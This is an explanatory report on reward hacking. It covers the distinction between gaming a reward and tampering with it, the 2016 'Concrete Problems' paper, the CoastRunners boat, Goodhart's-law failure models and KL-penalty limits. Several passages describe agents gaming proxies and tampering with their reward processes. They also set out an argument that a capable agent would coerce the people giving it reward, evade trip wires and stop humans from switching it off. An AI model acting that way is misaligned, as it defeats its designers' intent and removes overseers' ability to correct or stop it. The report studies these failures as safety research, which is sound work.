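# Reward hacking as an accident, and as a premise in arguments for AI catastrophe

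## What reward hacking, tampering and accident mean

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system high reward but defeats its designer's intent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among five practical research problems for machine learning and classes it as a kind of accident. Writers who argue that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, rely on stronger forms of the same phenomenon. The two literatures use mostly the same terms, but sometimes with different meanings.

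### Reward and what it stands for

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. Sutton and Barto, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on the subject, describe it as learning which actions to take in which situations to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. The program that acts is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. A robot that cleans a house, for example, receives a description of its surroundings at each step, such as a camera image, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new description. Nobody tells it which action was right. Its policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, and training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely and actions that led to low reward less likely. In the simplest case, the goal is to maximise the sum of all rewards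 from the next step to the last, $G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$. The robot can therefore learn to fetch the mop, which brings no reward itself, because the mopping that follows does.

This procedure does not guarantee that the number tracks what anyone wants. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto leave that to the designer, who must choose rewards so that an agent maximising them also achieves the designer's goal. For the cleaning robot, it helps to distinguish the intended objective, the proxy and the reward process. The intended objective is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here it is a clean house with everything where it belongs. The proxy is the measurable quantity that training optimises instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of visible clutter, which a robot can reduce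 by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. The reward process is everything that produces the number: the camera, the program that counts the mess, the householder who occasionally grades a room, and the links between them.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a small version of this robot in a world of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one a disposal bin. The robot can move, vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or lay a rug over it. The intended objective is to get dirt into the bin. The proxy, measured by a cheap sensor, is the number of cells that do not look dirty. A cell covered by a rug does not look dirty. Osei first compared two hand-written policies over 20 random layouts and found that they scored almost the same on the proxy. The policy that always covers dirt averaged 24.0,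 the maximum, and delivered nothing, while the policy that always carries dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and made 3.6 deliveries.

Osei then trained an agent for 500 episodes on the sensor's reward alone. It finished with a proxy score of 23, compared with 20 for a robot that never moved, and made no deliveries. Laying a rug takes one action and a delivery takes several, so random exploration is far more likely to discover the rug. The world was also small enough for Osei to calculate the gap between proxy and objective exactly. Every patch of dirt that drops out of the sensor's count ends up in the bin, under a rug, or still inside the robot when time runs out, so the rise in the proxy equals the number of deliveries plus the number of patches the robot hid or kept. Because Osei added the loophole on purpose and trained on one fixed layout, the experiment is more useful for illustrating the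 terms than for showing how often such loopholes occur.

### Gaming and tampering

The rug is a case of gaming, which is reward hacking that leaves the reward process intact and exploits what it rewards. The sensor works as built and the program counts correctly, but the designer chose the wrong thing to count.

Reward tampering means changing the reward process itself. A cleaning robot would be tampering if it rewrote the counting program so that every cell passed as clean, stuck a photograph of a spotless floor over its camera, or wore the householder down until he gave every room full marks. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) classifies these as tampering with the reward function, with its input and with the feedback that trains it, respectively, and gives a formal model of each. It informally describes tampering as changing the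 objective to fit the world, when an agent would normally change the world to fit the objective.

Sutton and Barto's textbook rules out tampering by definition. It treats the computation of reward as part of the environment and beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily, because that computation defines the task. This is a fair description of a program playing chess in a sealed simulator, but for a robot in a house it is an assumption about hardware that might be false. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that every task specification exists physically somewhere, as a reward function stored on a computer or as preferences in somebody's head, and that an agent acting in the real world can potentially reach both.

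*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives a practical reason to distinguish gaming from tampering. A designer can in principle fix gaming by improving the reward, for instance by counting a rug-covered cell as dirty. One of the biggest open questions about the approach, in Leike and colleagues' view, was whether designers could do this in practice for every loophole. A better count may not help against tampering, because the robot can bypass or overwrite it, so the designer may have to protect the software and hardware that produce the reward.

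The boundary is sometimes unclear. Putting a rug over the dirt has the same effect on the score as putting one over the camera, but the first alters the house and the second alters the instrument. This test fails when the instrument is a person's opinion, as when a robot gradually gets its owner used to dust. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an imaginary system that directs traffic, for which they see no clear distinction between satisfying users' preferences and nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

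It is also not always clear whether a surprising solution is reward hacking. The definition depends on the designer's intent, so the same behaviour can be reward hacking in one case and not in another. If the householder only wanted the floor to look presentable before guests arrived, using the rug was a good solution. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with exploited loopholes at one end and, at the other, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and proved pivotal in the game. They concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart.

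Authors also disagree about the terms. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues introduced reward hacking as "a generalization of the wireheading problem". Wireheading is an older name for tampering and refers to a wire running into the brain's pleasure centre. Everitt and Hutter cite a 1954 experiment in which rats with such an electrode pressed a button for stimulation until they forgot to eat and sleep. Amodei and colleagues thus treat wireheading as one kind of reward hacking and covering up a mess as another. Everitt and Hutter also use reward hacking as the broad term, but they define tampering so that it excludes gaming. The piece on specification gaming, which Everitt co-wrote with Krakovna and others a year later, uses "specification gaming" as the broad term and counts tampering as one kind of it.

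More recent papers still use these terms differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn during training and "specification gaming" for what they do once in use. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) follows the 2016 paper in treating wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking, then lists it as one of three separate categories of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering and wireheading. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because exploiting a measure can be distinguished from altering it under any of them. Using "reward hacking" broadly, to cover both gaming and tampering, has the advantage that each keeps its own name.

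### Accidents

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a 2016 paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poor design of a real-world AI system. In such a case, the designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built and deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results.

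"Unintended" here means unintended by people. What the robot does with rugs is exactly what its training reinforced, but if it does harm, that counts as an accident because the designer meant something else. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. First, the designer may have specified the wrong objective. This category includes reward hacking and harmful side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase while crossing a room. Second, the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. Third, the objective may be right but the harm may come from how the system learns, as when a robot experiments with a wet mop and an electrical socket. They treat privacy, fairness, security and deliberate abuse as separate subjects. Their definition does not limit how severe the harm can be. In their conclusion, they call small accidents a very concrete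 threat and say the risk of larger ones is harder to gauge.

Amodei and colleagues preferred to discuss accidents through practical problems in current machine learning that were ready for experiment. Public discussion of accidents had dwelt on extreme scenarios, above all a badly specified objective in a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Amodei and colleagues thought that such scenarios weren't needed for a productive discussion and that invoking them can make it needlessly speculative and imprecise. They cited two critics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had complained of this. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) more bluntly called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

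This was a choice of method, not a denial that the extreme scenarios could happen. In a conversation recorded in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei told Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, that the disagreement with people worried about the long term was "more tactical". Amodei wanted an empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher suspects a problem, tests for it, finds part of it and tries again, and only existing systems allow that. But Amodei also thought that these same problems, including reward hacking, would lead to Bostrom's scenarios in a system more powerful than humans.

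### Reward hacking as a premise

That last remark treats reward hacking as a premise, a claim used with others to support a conclusion. The result of reward hacking can be as minor as dirt left under a rug, so an argument for catastrophe needs further premises, for instance about how capable the system is, how much of the world it can affect, and whether people would notice in time and be able to stop it. The chance that all the premises are true is no higher than the chance that the least likely one is. Evidence for one premise also does not carry over to the others. Osei's robot shows that a trained agent can game a sensor, but not whether people could switch off a far more capable machine. Refuting a premise removes one argument for expecting catastrophe, though the conclusion might still be true for other reasons.

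The strength of the premise also matters. Anyone can check in a simulator that agents sometimes exploit a badly chosen reward. Two much bigger claims are that every proxy fails once a system optimises it hard enough, and that a capable agent will take over the process that produces its reward. Evidence for one of these bigger claims need not support the other.

One argument for catastrophe, which builds on gaming, is that no measurable proxy fully captures the many things people value, so a system that optimises a proxy hard enough will reach conditions in which the proxy is high and much of what people value is gone. If the system is powerful enough to bring about such conditions worldwide, and people cannot correct it in time, the loss is permanent.

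The other builds on tampering: a capable agent that chooses its actions for the reward they bring will find that it can get more reward by controlling the reward process than by doing the task. Because people could take back that control or switch the agent off, it then has a reason to permanently prevent them from doing either, even if they lose their lives or their control over the future as a result.

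## What the 2016 paper and the boat race showed

The 2016 paper's section on reward hacking covers both gaming and tampering. In it, Amodei and colleagues describe six sources of the problem and suggest ten remedies. Their first example is a hypothetical agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function, an error that lets data spill into memory where it does not belong, and uses it to get an enormous reward. A programmer would call the overflow a bug, but training reinforces exploiting it like any other successful strategy.

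Most of the paper's examples involve a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it might make messes to clean. It might also cover messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people who would tell it about new kinds of mess. At least one example really happened. Researchers tried to produce a circuit that kept time, using a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, but they got a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer.

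Reward hacking had turned up in so many fields that Amodei and colleagues suspected it had general causes, and was not just a series of unrelated design mistakes. Such causes would make the right objective hard to choose even for a competent designer. If the suspicion is correct, researchers could study the causes instead of patching one case at a time.

### Six sources of reward hacking

Partially observed goals are one such cause. The office robot has to judge cleanliness through a camera that shows only part of the office, so its designer may end up rewarding it for how few messes it sees. The robot can then earn full reward by closing its eyes. In theory, the designer can always avoid this, because any true objective has an equivalent reward that depends only on what the robot has done and seen. That reward would have to account for the robot's history. If the camera showed three spills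 a minute ago and now shows nothing because the robot has shut its eyes, there are probably still three spills. Amodei and colleagues note that such a reward often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is too hard to use in practice.

Complicated systems are another source of reward hacking. Just as longer programs tend to contain more bugs, the reward is more likely to have an exploitable flaw when the agent and its available strategies are more complex. The paper's example is the video game Super Mario, where it is possible in principle to run arbitrary code from inside the game.

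Abstract rewards cause trouble because no sensor measures them directly. A designer who wants to reward something like "the task is done properly" may have to train a neural network to recognise it, and neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples, which are inputs constructed to make the network give a wrong answer. A learned reward may take thousands of numbers as input, and an agent might be able to exploit it if the reward is absurdly high along just one of those dimensions.

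Amodei and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A designer might notice that a cleaning robot normally cleans more when it uses more bleach and other supplies, and so reward it for the amount it uses. The robot might then use more bleach than it needs or simply pour it down the drain. The use of supplies is correlated with cleaning only as long as nobody is optimising for it. Later writers have distinguished several ways such a correlation can break down.

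A feedback loop occurs when part of the objective reinforces itself. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats this as a special case of Goodhart's law. For example, a program might show popular advertisements in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, which make the advertisement more popular and its type larger still. A brief burst of clicks can therefore make an advertisement permanently dominant, although the designer only wanted to use clicks to find out which advertisements were most useful.

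The sixth source, environmental embedding, is closest to the arguments for catastrophe. Amodei and colleagues point out that even in a board game, some sensor or set of transistors has to compute the score, and that an agent that can act broadly enough could in principle tamper with it and give itself a high reward "by fiat".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concludes that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because some sequences of actions physically replace the objective with something else. This failure is often called wireheading. The paper describes it as particularly concerning when a human helps produce the reward, since this gives the agent an "incentive to coerce or harm them in order to get reward", and says it seems a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid.

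The claim is striking in a paper whose main example is a cleaning robot, but it takes up one paragraph and is qualified by the words "in principle". Amodei and colleagues describe an incentive that a sufficiently capable agent would have. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to build such an agent or how likely it would be to act on the incentive. They also don't say there whether the harm would be permanent or worldwide.

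"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that in the simple systems of 2016, reward hacking might not occur at all, or designers could correct it without much harm. For example, a company that finds a broken feedback loop in its advertising software can replace the software and loses some revenue in the meantime. The paper predicted worse problems with agents that have more complicated rewards and act over longer periods. Once an agent has found an easy way to get high reward, it has no reason to stop.

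### Ten remedies

The remedies differ in what they assume about the agent. Five change the reward but not the agent, so they work only if the agent does not find any remaining flaws.

Careful engineering means testing the software, proving parts of it correct and isolating the agent from its reward signal. Amodei and colleagues expect this to prevent some hacks, such as the buffer overflow, but not to catch every bug. Counterexample resistance means training a learned reward on inputs designed to fool it. Reward capping limits how much reward the agent can get, which removes the incentive to try unlikely strategies with enormous rewards. It doesn't help with the robot that closes its eyes, because that robot gets no more than the ordinary maximum reward. Using multiple rewards, for example by taking the lowest score, makes it harder to fool all of them at once. But some behaviours affect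 every score in the same way, as closing the eyes would if all the scores relied on the camera.

Reward pretraining, the last of the five, means learning the reward from data before the agent starts to act and then freezing it so the agent can't influence it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a frozen reward can't be corrected by further learning, which might create other vulnerabilities. A 2018 experiment, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces, supports the warning. Researchers trained a model to predict reward in Atari video games, froze the best version and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the frozen model kept rising while its actual score in the game collapsed, so an agent can still game a reward that it can't tamper with.

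Two other remedies work only if the agent is weaker than whatever is checking it. With adversarial reward functions, the reward is itself an agent, which searches for situations that the original agent rates highly but a human would rate poorly. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the one it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense". Trip wires are weaknesses that designers leave in deliberately and monitor, so that they can stop the agent as soon as it exploits one. They can reveal reward hacking but don't cure it. Amodei and colleagues also admit that a sufficiently capable agent might see through a trip wire and avoid it while still doing harm in less obvious ways. An untouched trip wire is therefore weaker evidence of safety the more capable the agent is.

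The other three remedies assume that designers can control how the agent plans, what it knows or what it tries to influence. Model lookahead applies to agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions. The designer cannot penalise such an agent once it has replaced its reward function, but can give it negative reward for planning to do so. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug but does not want to become an addict. Adversarial blinding trains the agent so that it cannot understand some part of its environment, such as how its reward is generated. Variable indifference would have the agent maximise reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate people. This comes closest to addressing environmental embedding, but it was the least developed remedy because it amounted to a description of the agent designers would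 like to have. Even with a working method, designers would have to make sure they had singled out the variables they really cared about.

Amodei and colleagues called all ten ideas preliminary and said that fully solving the problem seemed very difficult. Several of the ideas depend on the agent missing the remaining bugs, failing to recognise a trip wire or not knowing where its reward comes from. Such limits are reasonable to assume in a cleaning robot, but much harder to assume in the kind of agent that features in arguments for catastrophe.

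### The boat race

Writers sometimes credit the 2016 paper with an experiment in which a boat in a video game goes round in circles instead of finishing a race. Dharna and colleagues made this mistake as recently as August 2026. The paper came out in June 2016 and does not mention the boat. The experiment comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published on 21 December. The two are easy to confuse because Amodei is also the paper's first author and the post refers readers to the paper for a longer discussion.

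Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Finishing the race was the intended objective, and the score was the proxy.

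The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its movements to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally. Nobody was harmed, so this reward hacking was not an accident in the 2016 paper's sense.

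A prize for finishing would not necessarily have helped, because a repeatable reward eventually exceeds any fixed one unless the game ends first. To use invented numbers, if finishing earned 1,000 points once and each loop around the lagoon earned 60, the circling boat would pull ahead on its 17th loop, with 1,020 points. Doubling the prize to 2,000 points would only delay this to the 34th loop.

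Krakovna and colleagues diagnose the problem as poorly designed reward shaping. Shaping means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal, which makes the goal easier to learn. It can also change which behaviour is best, unless it is potential-based. In a potential-based scheme, the designer assigns every situation $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as how far along the course the boat is, and a step from $s$ to $s'$ earns the difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a boat that circles back to where it started loses exactly what it gained. Points for hitting reappearing targets don't cancel out this way. The diagnosis fits the mathematics, but the game's designers had chosen the points to entertain people, and OpenAI used them unchanged.

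The problem depended on the layout of the course as well as the scoring rule, so nobody could have found it by reading the rule alone. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon.

OpenAI's post is an informal account of one game, but other researchers have reproduced the effect in a much simpler setting. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes a boat race modelled on CoastRunners. The agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a square track and gets 3 points whenever it enters one of four arrow tiles in the direction of the arrow. Each move costs 1 point. Arrow tiles alternate with plain ones, so an agent that sails around the track earns 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. An agent that steps onto one arrow tile and back off earns the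 same sequence, so the proxy gives an agent no reason to prefer racing.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) used this environment for a different purpose, which required ten agents that raced properly. Those agents had to train on a hidden measure of true performance, because an agent that trains on the proxy alone discovers the exploit by itself, while its true performance stays at zero.

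OpenAI proposed three ways to avoid such problems, besides designing rewards more carefully. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, and since nearly all people try to finish the race, the agent would too. People could judge the agent's performance or share control with it, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, in which finishing matters because it matters in most racing games.

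The post also describes how the last of these might fail. An agent that has played many games in which driving off the road loses only a few points might wrongly infer that leaving the road matters little where the stakes are higher. If a neural network infers the reward, it may also assign high values to situations that correspond to no reasonable goal, which is the same problem that abstract rewards have.

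Training with human feedback soon had a similar problem. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people compared pairs of video clips to teach a robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Human feedback had replaced the score with another proxy, how a grasp looked to a person watching from one angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

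In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled Amodei's reaction to the boat at OpenAI. Amodei said "I love this boat" and thought that it explained the safety problem. Clark argued that the boat is no different from a language model that optimises a confusing reward for being helpful. The comparison is fair about the proxy, because neither a game score nor a rating of helpfulness is what its designer wants. It's less convincing about how easily people would notice a failure. Anyone watching could see that the boat was on fire and going the wrong way, but a flattering or subtly wrong answer can look just like a good one.

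### Sorting the examples

The boat's behaviour was gaming. The boat ran in Universe, software that OpenAI had released earlier that month. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), an agent there uses a computer as a person would, by looking at the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The boat earned its points by steering into real targets, which the game counted correctly.

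The table sorts the other examples in the same way, by whether the reward process still works as its designers built it.

| Example | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making messes in order to clean them | Gaming | The robot really does clean each mess it earns reward for |
| Covering up messes | Gaming | The camera works and correctly shows the cover |
| Pouring bleach down the drain | Gaming | The measure of bleach use is accurate |
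| Showing popular advertisements in larger type | Gaming | The clicks are real and the count is right |
| Evolving a radio instead of a clock | Gaming | The circuit really does produce a regular signal |
| Fooling a learned reward with an unusual input | Gaming | The network runs unchanged but gives a bad answer |
| Placing a robot hand in front of an object | Gaming | The camera works and people judge what they see |
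| Exploiting a buffer overflow in the reward function | Tampering | It corrupts the program that computes reward |
| Running code from inside Super Mario to set the score | Tampering | It rewrites the score directly |
| Interfering with the sensor that counts a game's score | Tampering | It changes the instrument |
| Coercing or harming a person who gives reward | Tampering | It changes the feedback by acting on its source |
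| Disabling the robot's vision | Tampering | It breaks the sensor |
| Closing the robot's eyes | Borderline | The camera is undamaged but no longer shows the office |
| Hiding from people | Borderline | Their opinions are unchanged but don't reach the robot |

Researchers have classified cases like the last two differently. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes an environment in which an agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can enter a cell that transforms what it observes. Because its reward depends on its observations, it earns the maximum by staying in that cell. The paper classifies this as reward gaming, together with the boat. Under this report's definitions it is tampering, because the agent changes the input used to compute its reward. Closing the eyes and hiding from people are also closer to tampering than to gaming, because both cut a link in the reward process. They are mild forms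 of tampering, though, since the robot can undo either at any moment.

The evolved radio, the boat, and the glitches that game-playing agents had already found and used to win were real cases of gaming, while the examples of tampering were mostly thought experiments. In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* still described existing cases of tampering, such as Super Mario, as "somewhat contrived" and left open whether tampering would be a problem in practice, given careful software design.

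Amodei and colleagues suggested studying reward hacking with more realistic versions of the "delusion box", a device from earlier theoretical work that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to receive high reward. In these versions, the opportunity for delusion would be a natural part of the environment. For instance, an agent in a sufficiently detailed physics simulation could change what it sees by altering the light waves around it. Researchers could then look for training methods that produce agents that pursue goals in the outside world even when an easier route to reward is available.

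## How a good proxy fails under strong optimisation

The proxy for the robot that pours bleach down the drain was a good measure of cleaning until the robot began to optimise it. One argument for catastrophe relies on proxies in general failing this way. Whether they do, and how much harm follows, depends on how the proxy differs from the intended objective. With some differences, optimising harder only wastes effort, while with others it makes the outcome worse.

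### Four types of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of proxy failure. In regressional Goodhart, choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also selects for errors in the proxy, so the choice turns out worse than its score suggested. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches states unlike those in which people observed the proxy, and its usual relation to the intended objective no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy without improving the objective, because the two were correlated but the proxy didn't cause the objective. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits someone's reliance on the proxy.

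*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives examples of two of these types of failure. Its regressional example is a basketball team chosen by height alone, which will be good, but not as good as its height suggests. Its causal example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. For the adversarial type, Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

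These types don't correspond to the distinction between gaming and tampering. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal type includes a teacher who simply changes students' grades. An agent that changed its own reward in the same way would be tampering. The failures in the rest of this section don't require tampering.

According to *Embedded Agency*, the types tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. A designer who has dealt with the first may therefore not meet the others until the system is more powerful.

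### Why extremal failures are hard to foresee

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes of extremal failure. One is that the proxy simplifies the true relation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benefit of using an amount $x$ of bleach is $x - 0.01x^2$, and that the designer uses $x$ itself as the proxy. For amounts up to 5, the proxy is wrong by at most 0.25, which would be easy to miss among the ordinary differences between cleaning jobs. But the benefit peaks at 25 when $x$ is 50, returns to zero when $x$ is 100, and is −200 when $x$ is 200.

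The other is a change of regime, where the relation between proxy and goal changes beyond some boundary. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Someone who has learned exactly how its readings relate to damage in ordinary weather will underestimate the damage in a storm.

Very precise data from ordinary conditions could reveal the small squared term in the bleach example, but no amount of data from ordinary weather would reveal what the instrument does in a storm. Strong optimisation selects states with extreme proxy values. In both cases these states are rare in the data, so they have little influence on the correlation that made the proxy look good. If only ten out of a million recorded states have an extreme proxy value, the correlation can be strong even if all ten turned out badly.

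Testing doesn't necessarily reveal that a proxy will fail. *Embedded Agency* notes that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation and then fail sharply, with little or no warning, once optimisation is strong enough. If a company tests a weak system and finds that the proxy and the objective rise together, it has learned only about the states that a weak system can reach.

One partial remedy is quantilization, which limits how selective a system can be. The system ranks options that people already trust by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction $f$, instead of taking the highest-scoring option. If the proxy is wrong by at most $c$ on average over the trusted options, it overrates the system's choice by at most $c/f$ on average. With $c = 0.01$, the limit is 0.1 for a choice from the top tenth but 10 for a choice from the top thousandth. Users are tempted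 to keep lowering $f$ for better performance until the proxy fails. They also need to know which options to trust and how large $c$ is, and *Embedded Agency* has no general answer to either question.

### What random error does

The simplest mathematical model treats an option's proxy score $M$ as its true value $G$ plus a random error $X$, so $M = G + X$. The true value is how well the option meets the intended objective, and the error is independent of it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, this is a model of regressional Goodhart, because the proxy differs from the goal only by noise.

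Suppose first that $G$ and $X$ both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they vary equally, on average half of any score comes from the goal and half from the error:

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}.$$

An option that scores 10 has an expected value of 5. The score overstates the option's expected value, but a higher score always means a higher expected value, so further optimisation still helps.

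Now suppose that large errors in either direction are more common, so that the density of $X$ falls only as $1/x^3$. A score of $m$ could come from any value $g$ together with an error of $m - g$. The density of that error is proportional to $(m-g)^{-3}$, which for large $m$ is approximately $m^{-3}(1 + 3g/m)$. It hardly depends on $g$, so a high score reveals almost nothing about the goal. Averaging over the normal distribution of $G$ gives

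$$E[G \mid M = m] \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

At $m = 10$ the expected value is now about 0.3 instead of 5, and at $m = 100$ it is about 0.03, so extremely high scores are a worse sign than moderately high ones. But the expected value never falls below 0, the average for an option picked at random, so in this model the benefit of optimisation vanishes without optimisation becoming harmful.

The second kind of error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Normal errors are light-tailed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between $G$ and $M$ among the options with the highest scores. With normal errors, this correlation goes to zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the errors follow a power law, such as $1/x^4$, with a thicker tail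 than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative.

This happens because a worse option needs a larger error to reach a high score, and the larger a power-law error has to be, the further it tends to exceed that minimum. Suppose the density of errors falls as $1/x^4$ and only options that score at least 5 are considered. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 4, and such errors average 6, so its expected score is 7. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 5, and such errors average 7.5, so its expected score is 7.5. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

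Even with this negative correlation, strong optimisation is no worse than none. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang combined power-law errors with a goal between 0 and 1, the expected value of the goal rose as selection became stricter, then fell sharply, and ended up where it would have been without selection. Their results suggest that a high correlation gives little protection. For heavy-tailed errors, they estimate that if the overall correlation is 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 percent can already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on how the goal is distributed. When the goal also followed a power law, the problem began only with far stricter selection, and when the goal's tail was thicker than the error's, the proxy became more reliable at the extreme.

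### When the errors depend on the outcome

Random error can do harm if the largest errors occur where outcomes are worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of $G$, but extreme errors are more common when $G$ is lower. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the expected value of $G$ falls without limit, even though ordinary checks of the proxy's average accuracy would show nothing unusual about the bad outcomes.

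To show how this kind of problem might arise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the user has already seen. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated this drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The highest-scoring version got 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the version that did best on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it suggests that feedback between an algorithm and its users makes such failures more likely.

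*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines dependent errors more closely and classifies outcomes by what happens to the goal. Goodhart's law is benign if the proxy stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. "Strong" therefore means a worse result here than in the 2024 paper, where it meant a negative correlation.

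Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the law is benign when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, even if the two depend on each other. In their example of the strong law, the goal has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger when the goal is lower. For high proxy scores $m$, the expected value of the goal is roughly $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. At a score of 10, it is about 0.01 if $b = 3$ and about 0.001 if $b = 4$. A lighter tail therefore makes the failure worse, the opposite of what one would expect from the models with independent errors. The effect of optimising a proxy thus depends on which outcomes have large errors as well as on how common those errors are.

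### Keeping a model close to where it started

If proxies are least reliable in unfamiliar states, an obvious precaution is to stay near familiar ones. Developers of language models try to do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. The score is the proxy. Training commonly includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model,

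$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the probability that the original model does. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model gives more answers that the original would rarely have given.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. The trained model can behave almost exactly like the original but very occasionally give an answer that scores far higher than it deserves. Suppose the original model exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A trained model that exceeds 1,000 once in every 100 answers raises its average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If it instead exceeds a million once in every 100,000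 answers, its average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. The model can therefore get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty, while its answers are on average no better than before. "Catastrophic" in the title means that the optimisation achieved nothing, not that it harmed anyone.

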